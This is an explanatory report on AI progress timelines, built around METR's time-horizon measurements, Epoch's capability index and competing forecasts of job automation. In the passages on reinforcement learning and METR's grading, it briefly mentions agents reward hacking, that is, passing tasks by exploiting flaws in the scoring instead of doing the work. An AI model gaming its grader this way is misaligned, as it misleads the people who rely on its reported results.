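# How fast AI is progressing, and whether it will soon replace human intelligence

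## What exponential progress and the replacement of human intelligence mean

The AI systems most debated in public are large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. These programs learn from very large amounts of text and can then answer questions, write software and work through long assignments. Developers and outside testers track their progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored in a fixed way. On several of these measures, the result doubles every few months. This doesn't settle whether machines will soon do the intellectual work that people do now, and well-informed people's estimates of when they might do so differ by decades.

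The disagreement sharpened in November 2026, when METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic, which makes Claude, had made about two years of progress at its earlier pace in one year, according to the summary in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Five days later, a group of forecasters at the AI Futures Project wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) that they all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows the work. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the probability of that at somewhat under 50%.

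Others drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same year. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses records of real work at OpenAI and Google to argue that the famous charts greatly overstate what AI systems can do on the job. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, accepts that the capability numbers are rising but rejects the inference that human labour will disappear. In an interview with Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, he said the large effects will take decades because so many things have to go right before a more capable model changes the economy. In a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Tawil divides opinion on AI's effects on work into three groups. The "alarmed" expect AI to replace a large portion of white-collar labour over roughly the next decade, the "patient" expect slow displacement over several decades or longer,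 and the "excited" expect more new openings for workers than losses.

Some of the disagreement is about definitions. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reports that Gary Marcus, a scientist and persistent critic of the industry, complained that none of the executives who announced a "singularity" in 2026 had defined it. Zvi, who expects far faster progress than Marcus does, also warns that people discussing timelines often mean different events.

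"Near-term" also needs a number, and about five years, until roughly the end of 2031, is a reasonable choice. The 2027 forecasts could come true years late and still fall within that period, but what the patient camp expects would not. Five years is also about how far ahead people make plans that depend on the answer. In AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan says that someone who expects AI to replace everything people do within a few years might sensibly rush to build wealth before their skills lose their value, while someone who expects it to amplify people should spend those years building skills.

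### Exponential growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it takes the same time to double however large it already is. If it starts at x0 and doubles every d months, then after t months it has reached

x(t) = x0 · 2^(t/d)

A quantity that doubles every 4 months doubles three times in a year, growing by a factor of 8. One that doubles every 7 months doubles about 1.7 times in a year, growing by a factor of about 3.3. Because growth compounds, the factors over five years are about 33,000 and 380. Much of the disagreement over dates is about which doubling time to use and how long it will hold.

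Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's best model in March 2024 could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes. A year later the figure was an hour and a half, and a year after that it was 12 hours. The first increase, a factor of more than 20, implies a doubling time of under three months. The second, a factor of 8, implies a doubling time of four months, so the growth rate was not constant. Anthropic says that if the trend holds, in 2027 AI could do tasks that take a person weeks. Another eightfold increase would bring the figure to 96 hours, or twelve working days, which is consistent with that projection.

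Exponential growth closes large gaps quickly, so people who expect it to continue do not worry much about AI's present shortcomings. Even Naam, who is skeptical, notes that a hundredfold shortfall is only about seven doublings, which would take a little over two years at four months each. Large errors in estimating the capability required also have a relatively small effect on the forecast date. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the task length AI must handle before it can take over coding. He cut it from three years to one, which moves the date by only about six months at his four-month doubling time.

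All of this arithmetic depends on the assumptions that the growing quantity is the one that matters and that a machine can do a job once that quantity reaches some value. The formula doesn't specify that value, so whoever reads the chart has to supply it. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say it is unclear what task length would correspond to full automation of coding, or whether any finite length would. If none would, task length could keep doubling forever without reaching full automation. Naam objects instead that the gap between benchmark results and real work is widening every month, in which case seven doublings on the benchmark do not produce seven doublings in real work.

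Whether AI progress is exponential also depends on how it is measured. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score per model, has risen at a fairly steady rate. Naam cites a rule of thumb that a gain of about five points on the index corresponds to a doubling of the task length that AI completes at 80% success. The same progress is therefore roughly linear on the index and exponential in task length.

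### From one task to all cognitive work

People use "replace" for at least five situations. A software engineer is a good example for all of them because, in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) identify software engineering as the profession where AI capabilities are furthest along.

1. Delegating a task. The engineer asks an agent to repair a fault in a program. (An agent is an AI model that has tools, such as a file editor and a web browser, and works through many steps on its own.) She reads the repair, tries it out, and sends it back if it is wrong.
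2. Automating a task. The agent picks up every fault report of a certain kind and repairs it, and the repair goes live once it passes the tests. Nobody reads it. People still decide which reports go to the agent and how its work fits with everything else.
3. Automating a process. Everything between a customer's complaint and a working new release runs without a person, including the decision whether the complaint describes a fault at all or a feature that the customer dislikes.
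4. Replacing an occupation. Employers have no use for software engineers in any part of the work.
5. General replacement. AI does all the cognitive work people do, as reliably and no more expensively. The engineer cannot retrain as a lawyer or a product manager, because the same has happened there.

None of these implies the next, and what stands in the way differs each time.

Automating a task takes more trust than delegating it. An engineer can delegate to an agent that fails one time in five because she catches the failures. She can stop checking its work only when failures are rare, do little harm, or are easy for a program to detect. Even the AI companies still mostly delegate. The Indian Express reports that METR found the speed-up at Anthropic came largely from researchers who use the models as assistants, though there are some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon play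 a larger role.

AI can be reliable at each step of a process and still often fail at the whole. If a process has ten steps and AI gets each right 95% of the time, with independent errors and no checking in between, the whole comes out right about 60% of the time. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model production in roughly these terms, as a sequence of steps that a firm can leave to people, do with AI's help, or hand over entirely in unbroken runs called chains. In their model, gains from better AI are non-linear, which makes sense if improving one step can join two short chains into a long one. The usual rule that each party does what it is comparatively best at can also fail. A firm may give AI a step that a person would do better because it sits between two that AI already does and each handover takes time. Counting the tasks AI can do can therefore overestimate or underestimate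 how much work it will take over. A process can remain unautomated long after AI can do most of its steps, and then be automated all at once.

An occupation is more than its processes. Narayanan and Kapoor describe software work as a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich", and AI has advanced most on execution. Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job* argues that firms buy bundles of tasks, and organisations also allocate authority and settle conflicts. AI may help with all of that without being able to replace the people who do it. For example, when sales and security want opposite things from the same program, someone with authority in the firm has to choose.

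The effect on workers also depends on which tasks AI automates. Autor and Thompson (2026) explain in *Beyond Job Displacement* that automating an occupation's simpler tasks leaves work that fewer people can do, which tends to raise wages, while automating its hardest tasks opens the rest to more people and tends to lower them. An AI that does only the routine repairs could therefore make the engineer scarcer and better paid, while one that does only the difficult design could make her easier to replace with a cheaper colleague. In both cases a person still has the job. Automation can also increase the number of jobs. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *There's no such thing as pro-worker AI* that when automation makes a product cheaper, people may buy so much more of it that the industry needs more workers than before. He is criticizing those who hope to design AI that is good for workers, since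 the result depends on the economy and not on the technology. For the same reason, counting automated tasks cannot show whether engineers will keep their jobs. But higher demand can only preserve jobs if the work still needs people, so this argument becomes weaker as AI gets closer to replacing people at all tasks.

In a passage from the Mounk interview that Kling (2026) quotes in *AI Links, 7/18/2026*, Narayanan expects AI to do any task that someone can specify precisely. He thinks people will keep the tasks that lack a precise specification, where part of the work is finding out what to do next. Economists sometimes call these interstitial tasks. They involve unknown unknowns, which he thinks people will be very unlikely to leave to AI. His prediction depends on human caution as much as on what AI can do, and a firm under pressure from less cautious rivals might hand these tasks to AI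 anyway.

Automating AI research could be a short cut to automating everything else, because the automated researchers could build systems that do all other work, each generation better than the last (recursive self-improvement). Lifland and colleagues reason this way when they give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, denies that automated research would be sufficient for superintelligence across all domains. The short cut is consistent with the claim that one step does not imply the next, because it is a causal hypothesis about one unusual occupation, which evidence could support or undermine. But it is the main reason anyone expects the whole sequence to happen within a few years, and showing that automating tasks is not the same as automating jobs does not refute it.

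### What counts as AGI

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is the usual name for AI that matches people across cognitive work in general. Definitions of it differ so much that two people could agree on every fact about a system and still disagree on whether it counts as AGI.

Unger and Narayanan, in *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, describe the vision as AI that can autonomously do everything a human can do. Large surveys of AI researchers have used a harder test, which requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI that could do everything a human can, but at ten times the cost, would pass the first test and fail the second. The Forecasting Research Institute, which polls experts and experienced forecasters, asks for AI that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The Indian Express describes AGI as a level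 at which automated systems outperform humans on most tasks.

A definition that requires AI to do every occupation is much harder to meet than one that requires most. Under "every", the date depends on the occupation AI is worst at, so a system that excels at law, medicine and engineering does not qualify until it can do all the others too. Under "most", a system can qualify while still failing at some occupations. Benchmark indexes are closer to "most", since strong results on some tests make up for weak ones on others.

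The AI Futures Project avoids the term in its forecasts and uses narrower milestones. Its "Automated Coder" is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Its "Superhuman AI Researcher" is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than have the best human researchers in the world with no AI. Only its "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, comes close to general replacement. These definitions are clearer than most, but the first two are easy to misread because they compare losing the humans with losing the AI. A company that would give up its engineers before its AI may still do best with both, and may keep hiring. Neither milestone covers work in other fields, such as accounting or diplomacy.

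### How the systems are made, and why it matters

Developers make a current model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model predicts each next word, or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to make the right continuation a little more probable. This gives the model broad knowledge and the ability to produce almost any kind of writing, but no particular tendency to complete tasks correctly.

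In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a scoring procedure grades each one, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. The method needs a very large number of grades, so grading has to be fast, cheap and hard to fool. It therefore works best on verifiable tasks, whose results a program can check, such as a calculation with a known answer or code that must pass tests. Developers can also train on grades from people or other models, but these are slower or less dependable, and a model can learn to get high grades without doing the work well.

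The engineer's job includes both kinds. A program can check in seconds whether her repair passes the tests. It takes years to find out whether her colleagues can still understand the code, or whether the firm should have built the product at all, and the answers may be arguable even then.

Systems trained like this are uneven, as one would expect. Researchers call this jagged capability, meaning that a system performs far above the human level on some tasks and far below it on others that people find no harder. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney, quoted in The Week, say AI "vastly exceeds us" at some tasks and is "hopeless at others any child can do". They conclude that humans and machines are not climbing the same ladder. If so, a phrase like "human-level" has a clear meaning only for a stated task, not for a system as a whole.

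Jaggedness also affects the measurements. A benchmark needs answers that someone can score quickly and consistently, and reinforcement learning needs nearly the same thing, so training works best on the tasks that are easiest to measure. Naam calls this a selection bias towards cut-and-dried tasks and away from messy real work. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR partly accepts this point about its own Anthropic estimate, acknowledging that the index behind it covers tasks that are easy to verify and might exaggerate the real improvement. METR also says the estimate could be too low if automating more research tasks speeds up progress again.

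## Timed tasks: how long a piece of work AI can complete

METR's best-known measurement, the time horizon, has the same limitation, because METR built it from tasks that a program can score. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. The task lengths that Anthropic cites are time horizons.

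Measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person makes it possible to compare AI models released years apart. Fixed benchmarks are poorly suited to this because AI systems soon answer nearly every question correctly (researchers then call the benchmark saturated), and scores on a harder successor are not comparable with the old ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that nobody has built a single test easy enough for GPT-2, a 2019 model that could barely produce a coherent paragraph, and hard enough for the models of 2025. But anyone can time a person on almost any task, so METR could put several sets of tasks on one scale and draw one trend through six years of models.

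### From human times to a horizon

The original March 2025 suite had 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* counts 66 single-step tasks that take a person up to 30 seconds, 97 tasks from the HCAST collection that take between about a minute and 30 hours, and seven AI research problems that take at least eight hours. One of the longer tasks is to write code that matches incoming payments across time zones and currencies without processing any of them twice. Its specification is 3,000 words long, and human experts took an average of 23 hours and 37 minutes, according to *The latest AI scaling graph* by Marcus and Ernest Davis.

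METR first times people doing the tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's measurements page, describes them as skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times (for three people, the cube root of the product of their times), so that one very slow person doesn't dominate the result. For tasks without reliable times, METR uses expert estimates or the time someone needed while checking the task for faults.

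METR then connects a model to a scaffold, a program that gives it tools and lets it act step by step, and starts six independent attempts by the resulting agent at each task. A scoring program grades the attempts. METR's staff then look for reward hacks, in which the agent passes by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work, and change the grade where necessary. The horizon therefore depends partly on what the staff count as cheating.

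Finally, METR fits a curve that relates success to human time:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here p(t) is the probability that the agent completes a task that takes a person t minutes, h is the 50% horizon (the value of t at which this probability is one half), and k determines how quickly this probability falls as tasks get longer. This is a logistic curve with the logarithm of human time on its horizontal axis, so going from 10 minutes to 20 has the same effect on the odds as going from 10 hours to 20.

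A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies between tasks of the same length, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes on the original suite. Among tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

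### What the 50% figure implies about reliability

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, is a good example. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives its horizons on the original suite as 4 hours and 49 minutes (289 minutes) at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. Those two points determine the whole curve. At 80%, success is four times as likely as failure, so (27/289)^k must equal 1/4, which gives

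k = ln 4 / ln(289/27) ≈ 0.585

With this value, halving the length of a task multiplies the odds of success by 2^0.585, or 1.5. The model's success rate therefore rises slowly as tasks get shorter, from 50% at 289 minutes to 60% at 145 minutes, 69% at 72 minutes and 77% at 36 minutes.

At 95%, the odds are 19 to 1, and the same curve gives

t = 289 · 19^(−1/0.585) ≈ 1.9 minutes

So a model with a 50% horizon of nearly five hours would have a 95% horizon of about two minutes. This is an extrapolation, not a METR measurement, and it relies on the curve keeping its shape far from the 50% point. At 99% the formula gives about seven seconds, which is hard to take literally. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because that would require many more tasks, including very short ones, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

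The difference between 50% and 95% reliability matters much more for automating a task than for delegating it, because nobody is there to catch the failures of an automated task. Still, METR finds very similar trends at 50% and 80% and expects the same at higher reliability. If that is right, and the 95% horizon doubles every four months from 1.9 minutes in November 2025, it would reach an 8-hour working day in the middle of 2028, and low reliability would delay automation by a few years rather than prevent it permanently.

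### The series since 2023

In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on an enlarged suite of 228 tasks, which it calls Time Horizon 1.1. The first five rows below come from that release. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Cotra (2026), who works at METR. METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
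|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
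| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours | beyond the suite's reliable range |

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. It put the effect on recent models at up to 20% in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, so the January values for those models are somewhat too high. The correction makes little difference overall, since 20% is about a third of a doubling.

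From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon grew by a factor of about 200 in 35 months, or one doubling every four and a half months. METR's own estimate of the doubling time is about 6.5 months if the series begins in 2019, 4.3 months if it begins in 2023, and 2.9 months if it begins in 2024. METR prefers an exponential to the other curves it has tried, but its estimates get shorter as the start date gets later, so no single doubling time seems to describe the whole period well.

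The choice of tasks also changes the result. When METR moved from its original task suite to Time Horizon 1.1 and measured the same models again, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, though the second figure is based on fewer models. The software that runs the agents also has some effect. On the original tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 122 minutes with METR's old system and 164 with its new one, a difference well within the margin of error.

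The figures for the strongest models are much less certain than those for early models. To locate a 50% point, METR needs tasks that a model usually fails as well as tasks it usually completes, and by February 2026 it had few tasks left that the strongest models usually failed. The top of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is more than 12 times the bottom, a difference equal to over a year of progress at a four-month doubling time. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that the central estimate for Opus 4.6 was twice that for the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months before. He concludes that nobody can tell whether this was a real acceleration or a statistical artifact. METR's David Rein told readers that its staff mean it when they call the measurement extremely noisy.

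METR responded by finding harder tasks. On 20 November 2026 it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), and the full title includes the claim that those capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises MIT Technology Review's account of the update. METR estimates that some of the new tasks would take people far longer than anything in the old suite, and some are more open-ended. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker on tasks that called for judgement. The Newsroom America article gives a doubling time of four months for the earlier plot, which is close to METR's figure since 2023 but much shorter than the seven months METR first announced.

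Timing people on longer tasks is expensive. Witkin reports that METR paid its testers $50 to $100 an hour before bonuses. At that rate, one attempt at a 167-hour task costs roughly $8,000 to $17,000, and one attempt at a 2,000-hour task costs $100,000 to $200,000 and takes a year. As models improve, METR will probably have to rely more on estimates of how long people would take and less on measured times.

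### Extrapolating to months and years of work

If a horizon of h hours doubles every d months, it reaches H hours after d · log2(H/h) months. The table starts from a horizon of 16 hours in May 2026. A work-month of 167 hours is 3.4 doublings away, and a work-year of 2,000 hours is 7.0. The doubling time is seven months over the long run, close to four months since 2023, and 3.6 months since 2024 on METR's original suite.

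| Doubling time | Work-month (167 hours) | Work-year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | May 2027 | June 2028 |
| 4 months | June 2027 | September 2028 |
| 7 months | April 2028 | June 2030 |

All of these dates fall before the end of 2031. The work-month dates are also earlier than METR's original projection, which Second Thoughts quotes. METR projected that within five years of March 2025, AI could automate many software tasks that take people a month, if the results generalise to real software work.

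The dates are for a 50% chance of success. Naam puts Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at 4 hours, two doublings lower, so the dates for 80% success are about 7, 8 or 14 months later, depending on the row. On the slowest path, AI then reaches a work-year in August 2031, just within the five years. The starting point could also be wrong in either direction, since METR says only "at least 16 hours" and considers anything above that unreliable with the suite it had in May. If the starting point is off by a factor of two, the dates move by one doubling time.

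Naam reports a rough estimate by Benjamin Todd, who founded 80,000 Hours, that the strongest models available later in 2026 could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Todd based the estimate on Anthropic's internal capability index. Six months after May, the 16 hours would have grown to 29 if the doubling time were seven months, or 45 if it were four. Todd's range lies between these figures, though they are comparable only if he means a 50% success rate. His estimate is weak confirmation of the trend, because converting the index into hours assumes that the two keep moving together.

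The largest assumption is that the growth rate will stay constant for another one to four years, on tasks much longer than any used to establish it. People also tend to misunderstand what a year-long task is. METR counts only coherent work that nobody could easily split up. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems therefore count as one-hour tasks, whereas debugging a complex system can be a long task if each repair exposes a new fault. Many people's working year looks more like the thousand problems. Second Thoughts remarks that most jobs don't require much planning or execution beyond a month, so AI may not need a 2,000-hour horizon to replace people in those jobs. Whether a 2,000-hour horizon would be enough depends on what the tasks leave out.

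### Doubts about the human times

The vertical axis of METR's chart depends on how long tasks take people, but METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 that are eight hours or longer. METR disclosed this itself, and Cotra gives it as one reason not to take the 12-hour figure for Claude Opus 4.6 literally.

Wrong guesses about human times could distort the trend, because the guesses are concentrated among the long tasks, which mainly affect the scores of recent models. If only those times are too long, the trend looks faster than it is, and if only those are too short, it looks slower. Doubling every human time in the suite would double all the horizons but leave the doubling time unchanged. METR's enlarged suite reduced the statistical uncertainty, so the upper limit of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3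 times. But METR calculates these intervals by resampling tasks and attempts, so they don't include errors in the human times.

Witkin objects mainly to the testers, whom METR recruited primarily through its employees' professional network. By his count, the original suite used 286 successful human attempts on 97 HCAST tasks, about three per task, many of them by the same people. He calls it unscientific to generalise from so few people, all from one social circle, to software engineers at large. He also finds it bizarre that METR paid them by the hour when it was trying to measure how quickly they could work.

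METR also paid bonuses for speed, which weakened the incentive to work slowly for hourly pay. By Witkin's own description, the fastest successful tester on a task earned a bonus equal to their hourly rate times the average time testers spent on it. For a tester earning $80 an hour on a task that takes four hours on average, the bonus would be $320. Working an extra hour would bring in $80, but the tester would lose money on average if the delay lowered their chance of coming first by more than 25 percentage points. Testers with no hope of coming first had less reason to hurry. METR also averages only successful attempts, which biases its times downward, because people who succeed at a hard task are probably faster than those who give up.

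The small sample is a good reason not to treat "four hours" as the time a typical engineer needs, but a weaker reason to doubt the trend. Random errors in individual task times partly cancel over a hundred or more tasks, and a bias that affects all tasks equally doesn't change the doubling time. Witkin says the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI may soon replace knowledge workers. His evidence casts much more doubt on the absolute numbers than on the finding that newer models complete much harder tasks than older ones.

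Witkin also objects that models may have seen some of the solutions in training, which could affect the trend. METR acknowledges that about 34% of HCAST tasks have public solutions. Witkin could identify 35 of the 46 groups of related tasks that METR used. Of those, eleven consisted of tasks with public solutions, and in another ten the tasks themselves were public. Marcus and Davis had the impression that most of the problems were unpublished, so the extent of the exposure is somewhat unclear. If later models have memorised more of the answers than earlier ones, some of the measured growth comes from memorisation.

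### The 50% bar and the choice of tasks

Marcus and Davis admire the care that went into METR's problems but consider its measure arbitrary because it combines task duration with a 50% success rate. The time a person needs to count the words in a passage, for example, depends almost entirely on the passage's length, and is a poor guide to whether a model will get the count right. They think one could assemble a reasonable collection of word-counting and question-answering tasks that average 30 seconds of human time, and another that average 20 minutes, and that GPT-4 would get half of each right. GPT-4's horizon of about four minutes would then depend as much on METR's choice of tasks as on the model.

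METR's own revision partly supports them. Changing the tasks raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, so a horizon depends on the task suite as well as the model. That rise is about 0.6 of a doubling, or two to three months of progress at recent rates, while the series from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6 covers more than seven doublings. Different tasks within the same fields could plausibly move the dates by months, but they would have to be very different to remove the growth.

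The 50% bar has a statistical justification. A fitted curve is usually most certain where there are plenty of successes and failures on both sides. METR also reports an 80% figure for those who want more reliability. Marcus and Davis also complain that the graph can't be used to predict which questions a model will answer correctly, and METR doesn't really disagree. It found that GPT-5 always completed a third of the tasks near its horizon and always failed another third, so much of a task's difficulty isn't explained by how long it takes humans. Someone who wants to know whether an agent can do a particular two-hour job still has to try it.

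### Why an 8-hour horizon would not automate jobs

METR says an 8-hour horizon would not let AI automate all jobs, partly because its testers came to each task with no knowledge of the project. An 8-hour task is therefore what a new employee or freelance contractor could do in 8 hours, and someone who has worked on the same project for years may need far less time. Naam cites an estimate that specialists are as much as ten times faster than METR's testers. At ten times faster, an 8-hour horizon corresponds to less than an hour of a specialist's work. If that gap stayed constant, AI would need another 3.3 doublings to reach an 8-hour horizon measured in specialists' time, which adds 13 months to a forecast if the horizon doubles every four months and 23 months if it doubles every seven.

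Most of the tasks also come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR later found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with very different horizons at any given time. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. A field whose horizon is 1,000 times shorter than the leading field's would need about ten doublings to reach the leader's current level. That would take more than three years if the horizon doubled every four months, and nearly six if it doubled every seven. These estimates assume that the weakest field improves as fast as the strongest. Second Thoughts doubts this by analogy with manufacturing, where the cost of solar panels has fallen faster with growing production than the cost of wind turbines. AI may likewise improve more slowly at some kinds of work.

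METR's remaining reason is that most jobs don't consist of well-specified tasks whose results a program can score. The original paper, as Witkin quotes it, lists several ways the suite is easier than real work. The agents don't have to coordinate or compete with anyone, they rarely have to conserve a limited resource, a single mistake rarely has serious consequences, and little changes around them while they work. METR turned such differences into a messiness score from 0 to 16. HCAST and the AI research problems average 3.2, and none scores above 8. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

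On the messier half of METR's tasks, no model in the original study succeeded more than 30% of the time, and Witkin argues that this should have been the headline result. That's a fair point about the models of early 2025, the best of which had a horizon of about an hour, but those models are now far behind the leaders. For a forecast, it matters more whether progress is slower on messy tasks. Second Thoughts reports that METR found fairly consistent results across different levels of messiness, which is some reason to think progress isn't slower. But no task scored above 8 for messiness, so the comparison is between tidy tasks and slightly less tidy ones.

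METR later found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when a program checks it. Judging by companies' internal records, horizons also seem to be shorter on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates a 46% success rate on the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks in October 2026. Months earlier, Claude Mythos Preview had reached 50% at 16 hours or more on METR's suite.

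## Whether the growth is exponential and what sustains it

METR bases its trend on one collection of tasks in a few fields. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, provides a partial check with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which it computes from dozens of benchmarks by many different groups. Growth in both METR's time horizons and the ECI sped up in 2024, so a quirk of METR's tasks is unlikely to explain the acceleration.

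### How the index combines benchmarks

Two models released years apart often have no test in common. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get around this by giving each model m a capability C_m and each benchmark b a difficulty D_b on the same scale. The expected score is then

score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b · (C_m − D_b)))

where the slope α_b determines how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If the slope is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73%, and a model two units above it scores 88%.

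A program adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. In the original paper, these were 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. If a 2023 model and a 2025 model share no benchmark, they can be compared through a 2024 model that took some of the tests of each. The formula doesn't fix the scale's zero point or unit, so Epoch chose them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. The scale has no maximum, and values shift slightly whenever Epoch adds new results.

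A single number per model doesn't show how its performance varies between tasks. Ho and colleagues found that some Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while some Gemini models did the reverse. They also warn that their benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning and cover only a small part of economically useful work. Developers can tune their models to well-known benchmarks, which would inflate the index.

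Even so, the score predicts METR's horizons fairly well, accounting for 85% of the variation in their logarithms, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data to check. The agreement is less impressive than it looks because both measures rely heavily on tasks that a program can score.

FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, shows why Epoch needs to combine benchmarks. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on Tier 4, the hardest part. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from April 2026, reached about 75%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 88% in June. The later scores are for a revised problem set, so the comparison may not be exact.

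Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Fable 5 are 12.5 points apart on the ECI. Putting their Tier 4 scores of 10% and 88% into the formula gives a slope of about 0.33 per point, so each ECI point multiplies the odds of solving a Tier 4 problem by 1.4. With that slope, a score rises from 5% to 95% over about 18 ECI points. The best models have recently gained 14 points a year, so even an extremely hard benchmark may distinguish between them for only about 15 months.

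### The frontier since 2023

The table lists some of the models that set a record when they came out, based on Epoch AI's data as of 1 September 2026.

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed by definition |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3 to 148.5 |
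| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed by definition |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 151.3 to 155.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 156.1 to 161.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Developers train them with much more reinforcement learning than they used for earlier models. Epoch AI finds that the record has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. An earlier Epoch analysis split the data by date instead and found about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 afterwards. The slopes in Ho and colleagues' paper convert to roughly 8 and 16. The rate from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 was 14.9, so there is little sign that the faster growth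 was brief.

No model released between Claude Fable 5 and mid-August beat it, while Epoch's trend line had reached 164.5 by then. This is weak evidence of a slowdown, because Epoch's 90% interval for a new record at that point ran from 161 to 170. The line reaches 168 in mid-November 2026, with an interval from 164 to 174. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 6 points higher than its July predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a separate index by Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models.

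The method Ho and colleagues used to detect the 2024 acceleration also reported an acceleration 38% of the time, on average, in artificial data that contained none. In the real data they found an acceleration by a factor of 1.95, just under their threshold of 2. That result alone would not be convincing, but Epoch later tested the acceleration by a different method.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight curves by how well they forecast. It fits each curve to the early data, checks the predictions for the next six months, then adds one more observation and repeats the process. On the ECI, METR's time horizons and a mathematics index, the best forecasts came from using two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. For time horizons, the lines were fitted to the logarithms. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three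 times as fast.

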